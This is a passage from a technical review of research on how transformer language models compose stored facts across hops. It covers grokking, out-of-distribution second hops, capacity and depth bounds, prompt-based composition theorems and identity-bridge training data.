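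By the same argument, the model should fail on OOD facts. A second copy of a fact in the upper layers lowers the training loss only if some training example uses it. OOD facts never appear as a second hop in training, so copying them there wouldn't lower the loss, and weight decay discourages storing anything that isn't needed. On an OOD question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, but the upper layers have no entry for the second fact. That fact is stored only in the lower layers, which the computation has already passed.

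Wang and colleagues checked the first half of this explanation. In OOD questions, the layer-5 vectors contained the correct bridge entity and second relation, just as in ID questions, so the failure must occur after that layer. Each of their OOD questions combined two OOD facts. Ye and colleagues tested mixed questions and found, as Zhang and colleagues did, that OOD facts eventually work as the first hop but not as the second.

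Zhang and colleagues tested the other half, the missing entry, more directly. After normal training, they continued to train only layers 5 and up on the OOD facts, with no two-hop examples. They fed these layers internal vectors for the subject and relation instead of the usual tokens. Accuracy on questions with an OOD second hop improved substantially, so the rest of the circuit could evidently use these facts once the upper layers had learned them in the right form.

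Zhang and colleagues also examined what the upper layers do when the model answers a single-hop question. A linear map fitted to other examples could predict the final vector almost perfectly from the vector at layer 5. The lower layers have already found the answer by that point, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. This explains how a model can be trained on an atomic fact thousands of times without its upper layers learning it.

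Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the architecture, since an ordinary transformer cannot share stored facts between layers. When they made the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, the model learned to compose OOD facts, though much more slowly than ID facts. But Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, later achieved OOD composition without shared layers by also presenting every atomic fact in the position of a second hop. This worked completely on a graph of 200 entities and partly on one of 2,000.

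### Comparing two facts instead of chaining them

Wang and colleagues ran a second task that also requires two facts, and here the model did generalize to OOD facts. The atomic facts give the values of 20 attributes, such as age, for 1,000 entities, with 20 possible values for each attribute. The composed examples compare two entities. Given "age", "Ana" and "Bruno", for example, the model has to predict whether Ana is younger than Bruno, older, or the same age. The OOD facts, 10% of the total, appeared in no comparison during training. The model again generalized only after long training, but it eventually compared OOD entities correctly too.

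The difference is that neither lookup depends on the other's result. The lower layers look up Ana's age at the position of "Ana" and Bruno's age at the position of "Bruno". The upper layers then compare the two ages and choose among the three possible answers. Both facts come from the same table in the lower layers, where the model has to store all atomic facts anyway, including the OOD ones. The upper layers need only the order of the 20 values, which they can learn entirely from ID facts.

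This contrast supports Wang and colleagues' explanation of the failure in composition. If models were generally unable to apply a learned rule to facts seen only in isolation, they should have failed the comparison task as well. Unlike comparison, composition requires a lookup that can't begin until another has finished.

In a harder version of the comparison task, the training data gave no attribute values for the OOD entities, only some comparisons between them and ID entities. For example, the data might omit Carla's age but include the facts that she is older than someone who is 40 and younger than someone who is 42. The model was then tested on comparisons between two such OOD entities, which required it to connect each one to a suitable ID entity. It answered 99.3% correctly. When Wang and colleagues asked it directly for the missing values, it also got most of them right, although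 it had not been trained to do so.

That result counts against a strict lookup-table picture of the weights, because a table containing only the associations in the training data would have no entry for Carla's age. Over the long training, the model must have combined about 50 comparisons per entity and attribute into a value that it could then use like any stored fact. But the result is about comparison, and doesn't show that a model can do the same for chains of relations.

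Wang and colleagues gave the same problem to GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of early 2024, with the relevant facts in the prompt. The best accuracy was 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The researchers take this as evidence for the power of knowledge stored in weights. The comparison is uneven, because the small model had trained on these facts for a very long time, while the large ones had to search through thousands of them in a single prompt. Newer models might do much better.

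### Raising the ratio in real data

Ordinary text may contain too few compositions to give a high enough φ. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tested this with questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark built from Wikipedia. They show that in a large random graph with an average of $b$ facts per entity, the ratio of possible $n$-hop chains to atomic facts can't exceed about $b^{n-1}$, which is $b$ for two hops. Wang and colleagues' graph had 20 facts per entity, so it allowed a two-hop ratio of up to about 20. The benchmark had only about one composed question for every two atomic facts, or φ = 0.5.

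Abramov and colleagues therefore used language models to generate more facts and questions. For the comparison task, they expanded 120 atomic facts and 60 questions about the locations of places to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions, which raised φ to 8. For the composition task, they expanded 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions, which raised φ to 6.25. They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on each task for up to 300,000 steps.

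The paper highlights accuracies of 95–100%, which come from the comparison task. When the facts were written as short triplets, the model reached 100% on ID comparisons and 96% on OOD comparisons, up from 59% on OOD comparisons without the added data. On composition, it reached 93% on ID questions but only 7% on OOD questions, up from 3% without the added data. With full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of triplets, OOD accuracy improved only modestly, even on the comparison task.

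Abramov and colleagues suggest that composition may need larger or more targeted additions to the data. A higher ratio alone is doubtful as a solution, since Wang and colleagues' OOD accuracy stayed at zero for every φ they tried. Abramov and colleagues' experiment is therefore consistent with the 2024 explanation, and it extends the same contrast between comparison and composition to facts in the style of a real benchmark. It can't confirm that the cause is the same, because they did not trace the circuit in their models. Their data is also only partly "real-world", since most of the atomic facts in both training sets were generated.

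Training on extra compositions mainly helps a model compose the facts that appear in them. This is useful if someone can generate compositions for every fact that matters, but it doesn't teach the model to compose whatever it knows.

### What a grokked model does with new facts

A model might still benefit from learning composition once if it could then apply it to facts it learns later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a graph the same size as Wang and colleagues', with φ = 18. They used transformers with shared layers, which can learn to compose the original OOD facts, and they caution that their results may not extend to ordinary transformers.

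Their baseline model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to consistently recover the right bridge entity in OOD questions. It learned to use that entity to produce the answer only later, and accuracy levelled off after about a million steps. He and colleagues trained another model with additional examples that combined each OOD fact from the test with an ID fact, using the OOD fact once as the first hop and once as the second. No training example combined two OOD facts. This model learned to answer the OOD questions within 300,000 steps, and whenever it was right, the logit lens showed the bridge entity in its middle layers.

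From this, He and colleagues argue that grokking is a gradual process in which the model establishes the path for ID facts early in training and then slowly connects the remaining facts to it, rather than suddenly discovering a new way to reason. This differs less from the 2024 account than it may seem, because the added examples effectively turned the OOD facts into ID facts, and Wang and colleagues had already found that at φ = 18 a model handles ID facts with almost no delay. The early path at φ = 18 is also compatible with the slow growth of the second lookup that Wang and colleagues observed at φ = 9. He and colleagues add good evidence that long training is unnecessary when the training data contain enough compositions of the right facts.

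They also found that the accuracy curve can be misleading. When they added only the examples with OOD facts as the second hop, accuracy on the OOD questions rose long after the model had fitted the training data, as in grokking, but they could not detect the bridge entity in the middle layers with the lens. The lens can miss information that is present, so this alone wouldn't prove that the model answered in a different way. However, these models also behaved differently when they learned new facts.

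For that test, He and colleagues fine-tuned the trained models on 2,000 new facts about existing entities. To prevent forgetting, they also included 8,000 old ID facts and all their compositions, none of which involved a new fact. Models that recovered the bridge entity could immediately use a new fact as the first hop of a question, with an old fact as the second. When the new fact was the second hop, they still found the bridge entity but failed to answer. To get these questions right, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts in compositions. The models that had reached high accuracy without a readable bridge entity memorized the new facts but couldn't compose them with old ones.

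The failure at the second hop adds to the 2024 explanation. In an ordinary transformer, a missing copy of the fact in the upper layers is enough to explain this failure. With shared layers, the second pass uses the same weights that learned the new fact, so the fact isn't missing and the problem must be in how the model looks it up. Mismatched input and output codes are a plausible cause. The logit lens could still read the bridge entity despite such a mismatch, because it measures a vector's similarity to output codes, while the second lookup depends on the vector's similarity to the input code.

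## What composition costs in parameters, data and depth

Wang and colleagues explained grokking by counting how many facts each solution has to store. If we count bits instead, we can also compare the storage each solution needs with the size of a model.

Suppose there are $N$ people and $R$ relations, and each relation links every person to a randomly chosen one. It takes $\log_2 N$ bits to specify one of $N$ people. There are $NR$ atomic facts and $NR^2$ two-hop questions, so memorizing every two-hop answer separately takes $NR^2\log_2 N$ bits. A model that composes needs only the atomic facts, which take $NR\log_2 N$ bits, or twice that if it has to store them in both early and late layers. For longer chains, memorizing costs another factor of $R$ with each hop, while composing costs at most one more copy of the facts. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $R = 10$, the approximate numbers of bits are:

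| Hops | Memorizing every answer | Composing with one copy | Composing with one copy per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

The million bits of two-hop answers contain no more information than the 100,000 bits of facts, because the facts determine all the answers. A model that memorizes the answers cannot use this redundancy.

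### Inferring the number of copies from a model's capacity

These counts could be used to infer how a model answers two-hop questions without looking at its activations. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that well-trained transformers can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the two-hop example would need about 50,000 parameters with one copy of the facts, 100,000 with two copies, and 500,000 with memorized answers. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), Johnston, Sanz and Belrose trained transformers of different sizes and checked which scheme best matched what the models learned.

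They generated between 1,000 and 250,000 fictional people, each with 17 random relations to other people and four properties, such as an employer, that could appear only in the last hop. Their models had 250,000 to 15 million parameters, most of them in four layers. The training data contained all the atomic facts as one-hop questions, and ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. They trained until the loss had almost stopped falling, which typically took about 10 million steps.

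The estimate of how much a model has stored is the number of bits needed to specify all the answers minus the bits the model is still missing, which is its total loss on those answers. For example, a model that can only guess among 1,000 people is missing about 10 bits per answer. If it gives the right person a probability of 1/2, it's missing 1 bit and has stored the other 9.

For two-hop questions, Johnston and colleagues first work out how well the model must know each fact. If the model assigns the right two-hop answer a probability of 1/4 and looks up both facts in the same table, each lookup must succeed with a probability of about 1/2. The same loss therefore gives a different estimate of the stored bits for each scheme the model might use to answer. A scheme is implausible if its estimate is far from the model's known capacity.

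When the models answered directly, the two-copy scheme fitted a capacity of 2 bits per parameter far better than the other two schemes. When they wrote a chain of thought, they learned more than they could have stored at that capacity with two copies of each fact, and the results approached the prediction for a single copy. We would expect this if each written step lets the model reuse the same table. Reusing layers, as in the recurrent-depth transformers of *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), might have the same advantage without written steps.

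Johnston and colleagues don't consider this conclusive. They measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter in their own one-hop experiments. That alone wouldn't overturn the result, because the one-copy and two-copy estimates differ by nearly a factor of two. A bigger problem is that the estimated content didn't grow linearly with model size. It began far below 2 bits per parameter, approached that value, and then levelled off as fewer facts were left to learn, so the match covers only a limited range of sizes.

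Their tests on held-out questions provide separate evidence that the models use two different tables. They removed some of the two-hop questions from training, for example every question that used a certain fact as its second hop, but always kept the fact itself as a one-hop question. Without a chain of thought, the models could answer new combinations of facts only if they had seen each fact in the same position in another two-hop question.

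The result is stricter than what Ye, Zhang and their colleagues found with bare symbols, where facts seen only in isolation eventually worked as the first hop. The difference in format might explain this. With bare symbols, the single facts already train the model to produce the bridge entity at "performer". In Johnston and colleagues' data, a question mark comes before the answer, so a model can learn the single fact without producing the bridge entity at that word.

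Other results fit less well. Johnston and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the bridge entity from the models' activations, and the classifiers did no better on models that composed facts than on models that had memorized answers. With a chain of thought, the models seemed to store each fact once but didn't consistently generalize as a single table would allow. For example, they never generalized to people who had not appeared as the first entity of a two-hop question.

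### When small models stay stuck in memorizing

In another experiment, Johnston and colleagues reduced the number of relations from 17 to 4. The models then barely learned the atomic facts, failed on every kind of held-out question, and stored about as much information as we would expect if they had memorized each two-hop answer separately. Storing two copies of the facts would have taken only about half as many bits.

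The cause seems to be how often each question appeared. With 4 relations, there are four times as many different two-hop questions as one-hop ones, but the training data still contained ten times as many two-hop examples. Each two-hop question therefore appeared 2.5 times as often as each one-hop question, compared with about 0.6 times as often with 17 relations. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the models learned the two-hop answers first, because these reduced the loss most, until they had no capacity left. To learn the atomic facts needed for composition, they would have had to forget some of those answers, which would have temporarily raised the loss.

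This could also explain why Wang and colleagues' transformer moved beyond memorizing answers. It had far more capacity than it needed, so it could learn the two lookups while still storing the memorized answers. Spare capacity may therefore help a model learn the solution that needs less capacity, though neither group tested this directly.

### More hops need more training questions

Composing four facts takes far fewer bits than memorizing four-hop answers, but a model still has to learn to compose them from examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how many examples this takes in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on short profiles that stated the facts about each person, and on directly answering questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?"

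They arranged the people in five levels, with every relation leading from one level to the next, and all questions began at the bottom level. They counted a task as learned if a model answered at least 80% of held-out questions correctly. The smallest training sets that achieved this were:

| Dataset | Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
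| 250 people, 10 relations | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
| 500 people, 20 relations | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| | 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

In the larger dataset, each additional hop required ten times as many questions. For the most hops, the model needed two million questions to learn to chain 8,000 facts. With half as many it reached only 6%, so the change from failure to success is abrupt. The share of possible questions the models had to see fell with each hop, so they did not simply memorize the questions.

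Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which is plausible but based on only three chain lengths, with one training-set size for each two-hop task. They also stopped training after 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for the hardest task. The models in the grokking experiments generalized only after hundreds of thousands of steps, so longer training might have eliminated some of the failures. On the smaller dataset, larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, needed as many questions as the small one. A pretrained GPT-2 needed at least as many as the model trained from scratch.

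Yao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of relation combinations, which is $R^k$ for each starting person, rather than to the length of the chain. To test this, they fixed the first two relations in every four-hop question, and the model then learned the task from 20,000 questions instead of two million. But this also effectively shortens the chain, because a model can learn where the two fixed relations lead from each person as a single step. The experiment shows that four-hop questions are easy when there are few combinations, but the model may no longer be performing four lookups.

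Yao and colleagues reduced the requirement with a curriculum that began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop ones. On the larger dataset, the model needed 100,000 four-hop questions, a twentieth of the original number. Including the curriculum's 132,000 shorter questions, the total fell by a factor of about nine. When they mixed the same shorter questions into training from the start, the model still needed two million four-hop questions. The order matters, probably because a model that can already do two hops has to add only one more lookup at each stage. In the model trained without a curriculum, the layers for the first three bridge entities all began to work at about the same time, around step 17,000.

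*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a similar contrast for a related task. The model must chain $k$ hidden permutations of $N$ items, alternating with permutations that the prompt supplies. The proof covers "statistical query" learners, which learn from averages over the data instead of individual examples. If such a learner has a realistic amount of computation and sees only final answers, the number of examples it needs grows like $N$ to a power proportional to $k$. With a curriculum that doubles the chain length at each stage, the number of examples that gradient-based training needs is only polynomial in $N$ and $k$.

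### About one more layer for each hop

Yao and colleagues studied how the 12-layer model answered four-hop questions by swapping in activations from questions that had a different entity at one hop and the same entities at the others. Replacing the first bridge entity had the strongest effect in layer 1, replacing the second had its main effect in layers 2 and 3, and later entities mattered in later layers. The model had extended the two-stage circuit that grokking produces into a longer series of lookups. It did all of them at the last position because the relations come before the person's name in these questions.

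If each lookup needs its own layers, shallow models should fail on long chains. Yao and colleagues tested this on the smaller dataset, with enough training questions for a 12-layer model to succeed:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To exceed 90% accuracy, models needed three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. But by the 80% standard the paper used for training data, four layers were enough for both three and four hops. The paper describes these runs as preliminary.

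They also prove a lower bound on depth. For a transformer with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads, vectors of $d$ numbers and $p$ bits per number, there are relations for which answering $k$-hop questions requires

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

The proof treats the problem as a communication problem. The model reads all the relations before the person's name, and only attention can carry information about the relations to the last few positions. Attention can carry at most $4LpdH$ bits in total. Even with only two suitably chosen relations, chains of length $k$ can produce at least $(3/2)^k$ different functions, and distinguishing them takes more than $k/2$ bits.

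The bound grows in proportion to $k$, but it's far too weak to explain the experiments. With 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, it requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. It also assumes that the person's name doesn't affect where the model attends. Yao and colleagues see no obvious way that dropping this assumption would make the task easier, but they haven't proved the bound without it. The evidence for one layer per hop is therefore mainly experimental.

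### Storing answers in the embeddings

The bit counts at the start of this section don't depend on where a model stores its facts. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a model can store them in its embeddings instead of its MLP layers. In the simplest version, the embedding of "John Lennon" contains a short code for each of his $R$ answers, such as his spouse and his birthplace, and a small MLP picks out the requested one. The embedding then needs about $R\log N$ numbers.

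Extending this to $k$ hops in a single pass would require the embedding of "Imagine" to contain everything the model can reach from it in $k$ steps, which takes about $R^k\log N$ numbers. Over all $N$ entities, the total is roughly $NR^k\log N$, as many as memorizing every answer would take. The alternative is the design with a complete table of facts in each of $k$ layers, which keeps the embeddings small.

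With a chain of thought, one layer is enough for any number of hops, because the embedding of each written name already contains the next set of answers. For 1,000 entities and 10 relations, the three constructions need roughly the following sizes, leaving out constant factors:

| Construction | Layers | Numbers per embedding | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of facts in every layer | $k$ | 15 | 10,000 |
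| All reachable answers in the embedding | $k$ | 1,000 for two hops, 100,000 for four | same as the embedding |
| Chain of thought | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Ravfogel and colleagues' lower bound for direct answers relates the number of bits $W$ in the attention and MLP weights to the number of bits $D$ in each embedding:

$$W \ge (R-1)\,N\log_2\frac{N}{e} - ND - RD.$$

In the example, the bound is about 77,000 bits minus 1,010 for each bit in an embedding. It reaches zero at about 76 bits per embedding, or about five 16-bit numbers, so it constrains only models with extremely small embeddings.

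A different bound covers larger embeddings, but it's weak too. For two-hop questions with 10 relations, it has no effect until there are at least 20,000 entities. For a million entities, the minimum it sets is under 100,000 bits of weights, whereas one copy of the facts takes about 200 million. Ravfogel and colleagues expect the true requirement in this range to be higher and leave the gap open. They have proved that a model of a certain size can answer directly and that a much smaller one is enough with a chain of thought, but not that a model with embeddings of ordinary size needs the larger size to answer directly.

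They also trained one-layer models on 2,048 entities, with vectors of 256 numbers. With a chain of thought and trainable embeddings, accuracy was nearly perfect even for four hops and 16 relations. Without a chain of thought, accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops and relations grew. This agrees with the theory, but a single layer also can't do successive lookups. We therefore can't tell how much of the failure comes from small embeddings and how much from lack of depth.

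### Facts in the prompt are a different problem

Several well-known theorems about composition in transformers concern facts that are written out in the prompt. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists, for instance, the performer of every song and the spouse of every performer, and then asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They prove that a single attention layer can't do this reliably for $n$ songs and $n$ performers if

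$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n,$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the number of values that each head outputs, and $p$ the number of bits per value.

The layer has to collect all its information at once. At the token "Imagine", it can search for the sentence about that song, but it can't search for John Lennon's spouse because it hasn't found John Lennon yet. It would have to collect information about the spouses of all $n$ performers, which takes $n\log_2 n$ bits. Each head contributes only a weighted average of the tokens it attends to, and the sentences about spouses contribute only $d+1$ numbers to that average, where $d$ is the number of values per head. A layer with 12 heads, 64 values per head and 16 bits per value can therefore carry about 12,500 bits, which is too few once the prompt lists more than about 1,200 performers. If a layer can carry only half the bits it needs, it gets at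 least a sixth of the questions wrong on average over random facts.

Peng and colleagues note that the result doesn't hold for models with several layers, because a second layer can start its search after the first has found John Lennon. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends this kind of bound to deeper models, but for a harder task in which every function takes an additional input from the prompt. Yao and colleagues point out that this proof doesn't cover ordinary $k$-hop questions.

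Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, show how much depth helps a model combine facts in its prompt. In their task, the model starts at the last letter of a sequence and must find the letter it reaches after $k$ hops. Each hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current letter, then moves to the letter right after it. In "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to "b", and a second leads to "c". A transformer with only $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers can solve this task, even though it is defined as $k$ steps in a row.

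A model can double the number of hops it follows with each added layer. The model first computes, for every position, where one hop leads. In the next layer, each position copies the result stored at the position it reached, which gives the destination two hops away. Another layer gives four hops, then eight. Sanford and colleagues found that trained models do this too: four layers handled up to 4 hops, five up to 8, and six up to 16. Assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computation, they also prove that the number of layers needed for $k$ hops must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$ unless the model is very wide.

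Neither result transfers directly to facts in the weights. Peng and colleagues' bound limits how much information attention can collect from the prompt, but stored facts don't have to pass through attention. Both results also assume the model can perform any computation at a single position. This is reasonable if the facts are in the prompt, but for stored facts it removes the problem of capacity, because a model with unlimited MLPs could keep a table of every $k$-hop answer.

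The doubling trick also needs a position in the prompt for every fact, so that the model can combine the next two hops at one position while it computes the first hop at another. When the facts are in the weights, the "Imagine" question has no position for John Lennon, so the model can't look up his spouse until it has identified him. Facts in the prompt also avoid the problem of layer order, since attention can read them in any layer.

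One theoretical result does apply to stored facts. Yao and colleagues explain that, under another standard conjecture, no fixed number of layers can handle chains of every length, even with only five entities and relations that rearrange them. The result doesn't establish how fast the number of layers must grow with chain length $k$. With five entities, growth in proportion to $\log k$ is enough, because the model can combine neighbouring relations in pairs, keep combining the results in pairs, and then apply the final relation to the starting entity. But a relation over 100,000 people takes about 1.7 million bits to describe, and a vector of 768 16-bit numbers holds only about 12,000 bits. A model with that many people to cover can't generally hold a combined relation in one activation, so it plausibly has to look up the entities one after another.

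## Which training examples let a fact serve as the second hop

Training on a fact in isolation doesn't let an ordinary transformer use it as the second hop. To test which training examples do, Ye and colleagues picked a set of facts and deleted every composed training example that used one of them as the second hop. If the fact about Lennon's spouse were in this set, the training data would still include it on its own and as the first hop of questions such as "Where was John Lennon's spouse born?". The data would also include questions about Lennon's birthplace in which he is the bridge entity, and questions about other people in which "spouse" is the second relation.

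Even so, the trained model consistently failed on new questions that needed one of these facts as the second hop, while its accuracy on other questions didn't change. So the model must see each individual fact used as a second hop in training, not just its entity or relation. Partway through training, the model also did better on facts that had appeared more often as a second hop.

In three-hop questions, too, facts seen only in isolation worked as the first hop but not as the second or third. A model trained only on compositions, without any single facts, still learned to answer new combinations of the same facts, though it took considerably longer.

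### Why isolated facts work as the first hop

Single facts and two-hop questions share the same vector at "performer", and this vector can contain the bridge entity long before the model can use it. The logit lens already recovered the right bridge entity in 81% of OOD cases when Ye and colleagues' model had learned to compose ID facts but couldn't yet use OOD facts as the first hop. Ye and colleagues then compared the vectors that different facts produce for the same entity. Early in training, these vectors pointed in scattered directions. As the model learned to compose ID facts, the vectors from ID facts formed a tight cluster for each entity. Much later, the vectors from OOD facts joined the same clusters, and accuracy on questions with an OOD first hop rose as they did.

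Zhang and colleagues tested whether the similarity affects the answer. They replaced the vector for Lennon at "performer" with one that a different fact produces for him, such as a fact about another of his songs, and checked whether the model still answered "Yoko Ono". Replacements from ID facts began to work when accuracy on ID questions rose, and those from OOD facts began to work later, as the model learned to use OOD facts as the first hop. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model depends on what the vector contains.

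The OOD vectors seem to join the clusters because ID facts about the same entities have already formed them. When Ye and colleagues removed the single ID facts from training, OOD facts stopped working even as the first hop. Lowering the share of ID facts to 50% or 30% had the same effect, while 80% was enough. They call the success of the first hop illusory because it's a side effect of training on other facts. That seems too harsh, since the model does retrieve the isolated fact and pass the result to a second lookup, but the ability does depend on the mix of training data. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ability appeared but fluctuated a lot during training.

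The larger model also formed its clusters of ID vectors well before it could answer the ID questions, so a consistent vector for the bridge entity is not enough. The model still has to learn the second lookup.

The positions of the clusters also reflect how entities are connected. Zhang and colleagues found that two entities had more similar vectors, on average, if many of the same entities led to both or if both led to many of the same entities. A lookup table that assigned entities unrelated codes would not show this pattern. In a random graph, however, few pairs of entities share many neighbours, so the strongest similarities are based on little data.

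### Teaching the upper layers directly

Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between words and confirmed that training on single facts does not teach the upper layers to perform the second lookup. Blocking attention from "spouse" to "John Lennon" in layers 6–8 barely reduced the model's recall of the single fact, but blocking attention from "spouse" to "performer" in the same layers reduced its accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero.

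In the same study, the vector that the first hop had produced for the bridge entity after layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the vector for that entity's own name after layer 1. At layer 4, its similarity to the entity's raw embedding was 0.35. So a model can compose ID facts perfectly even when its vectors for an entity as an input and as the output of the first hop are largely mismatched. The mismatch does no harm for ID facts because composed examples train the upper layers to look up those facts using the vector that the first hop produces.

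The obvious fix is to train the upper layers on all the facts. Zhang and colleagues fed the ordinary embeddings of "John Lennon" and "spouse" straight into layer 5, and did this for every single fact after each pass through the normal training data. In another version, they trained the lower and upper halves separately on all the facts, and used the whole network only for the composed examples. The accuracies were roughly:

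| Training | OOD first hop, ID second hop | ID first hop, OOD second hop | Both hops OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | over 80% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Upper layers also trained on all facts | 6% | near 100% | 4% |
| Each half trained separately on all facts | 25% | high | 15% |

The upper layers learned to use OOD facts as the second hop, but those facts then almost stopped working as the first hop. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the upper layers were learning the same facts in two conflicting forms. The separate training raised both low figures about fourfold, which supports this explanation, but it didn't solve the problem.

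### Adding examples that map an entity to itself

Lin and colleagues tried to make each entity's input and output codes match by changing the training data. They added a set of examples, called an identity bridge, in which the input and the answer are the same entity, for example "John Lennon" → "John Lennon". They trained on these and on single facts, without any composed examples, so every two-hop question in the test was out of distribution.

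Their dataset is more regular than a random graph. Subjects, bridge entities and answers are three separate groups. There is one second-hop relation, and the number of first-hop relations, $C$, sets the complexity of the task. Each subject has $C$ bridge entities and $C$ possible answers. At $C=1$, all the models answered nearly every two-hop question correctly once the training data included the identity examples. As $C$ rose to 9, accuracy declined steadily in GPT-2 and in models built like LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma. Pushing the models more strongly toward simple solutions, through weight decay or smaller initial weights, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

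Each identity example helped only with the entity it covered. When Lin and colleagues kept the identity examples for some bridge entities and removed or corrupted the rest, two-hop accuracy closely matched the share they had kept. The models evidently didn't infer a general rule that an entity is the same thing whether it appears as an input or an output.

To explain the effect, Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that simply adds up the embeddings of all the tokens in a question and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. Each token then contributes its own row of scores, and the total for a candidate answer $y$ is

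$$\text{score}(y)=W_{\text{Imagine},\,y}+W_{\text{performer},\,y}+W_{\text{spouse},\,y}.$$

The relations mostly select a group of entities, with "performer" favouring bridge entities and "spouse" favouring final answers. To single out Yoko Ono from the other final answers, the row for "Imagine" has to favour her, although no training example contains both her and the song.

Gradient descent can produce this link through implicit regularization, its tendency toward certain solutions among the many that fit the data. In this model, it tends toward the matrix $W$ that separates right from wrong answers by a fixed margin and has the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it's low when the rows repeat a few common patterns. A simplified version of the calculation leaves out the relations and everything that all chains have in common, and looks only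 at the scores within one chain:

| Input | Score for John Lennon | Score for Yoko Ono |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 1 | $x$ |
| John Lennon | 2 | 1 |

The two single facts require the scores of 1. The identity example requires the 2, because "John Lennon" on its own must score John Lennon at least 1 higher than Yoko Ono. No example determines $x$. The nuclear norm is 2.83 at $x=0$ and falls to its minimum of 2.5 at $x=0.5$, where the second row is exactly twice the first. Minimizing the norm therefore links "Imagine" to Yoko Ono. Without the identity example, 0 can replace the 2, and the norm is then already at its minimum of 2 when $x=0$.

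For $C=1$, Lin and colleagues prove that with identity examples and enough entities, the minimum-norm solution answers every two-hop question correctly. Without identity examples, it answers none correctly, because the bridge entity always scores higher than the right answer. The theorems depend on a technical assumption about the solution's uniqueness. They also describe the minimum itself, but the general gradient descent result the paper cites guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point of the problem, which may not be that minimum.

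Xu and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by following the training process. They treat a two-hop question as an analogy. If two entities share a property, training gives them similar vectors, and a further fact about one carries over to the other. "Imagine" leads to John Lennon, and the identity example makes "John Lennon" lead to John Lennon as well, so the two share a property. What the model learns about Lennon's spouse can then transfer to "Imagine". They proved that without identity examples, the two vectors stay nearly at right angles and nothing transfers.

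Xu and colleagues prove in their general theorem on analogies that the two vectors become almost parallel and that at some point in training the model makes no errors on the untrained conclusions. The theorem applies to one attention layer followed by a linear layer, and all token embeddings must be at exact right angles to each other, which takes at least one dimension per token. The proof assumes that the attention layer is trained before the linear layer, with small initial weights and a small learning rate, and that the examples of shared properties are more frequent than the further facts. Xu and colleagues report that equal frequencies also work in practice.

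This model has to learn which entities share a property before it learns the further facts. In the reverse order, it can fit the training examples but fails to transfer them. For two-hop questions, this suggests that the performer facts and identity examples should come before the spouse facts. Identity examples are necessary here only because the rest of the training data consists of single facts. The grokking experiments show that composed examples can teach the second lookup without them.

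### Two lookups or one direct link?

A one-layer model can't retrieve "John Lennon" and then use it for another lookup. When it answers "Yoko Ono", it uses a learned direct link from "Imagine" to her. Lin and colleagues accept this and call it a shortcut. They argue that ordinary GPT-2 models mostly use the same shortcut, since their score tables look like the one-layer model's and the accuracies of both decline together as $C$ grows.

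The decline fits this explanation well. In the single facts, each first-hop relation has its own group of bridge entities, so a model that adds separate scores for the subject and the relation can find the right bridge entity. But the final answers all come from one group, whichever relation leads to them. The direct link from "Imagine" to its $C$ possible answers doesn't identify which of them goes with "performer", and adding separate scores can't in general store that pairing. A model that found the bridge entity first wouldn't have this problem. Together with the score tables, the similar curves make the shortcut plausible, though similar curves don't prove that two models work in the same way.

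The evidence from large models is weaker. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts and then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of". For questions that the model could now answer, the probability of the right city had increased considerably. They interpret this as a direct link from the novel to the city. However, since a novel can't be born anywhere, the model might fill in the author by itself and then retrieve the author's birthplace, which would also make the right city more probable.

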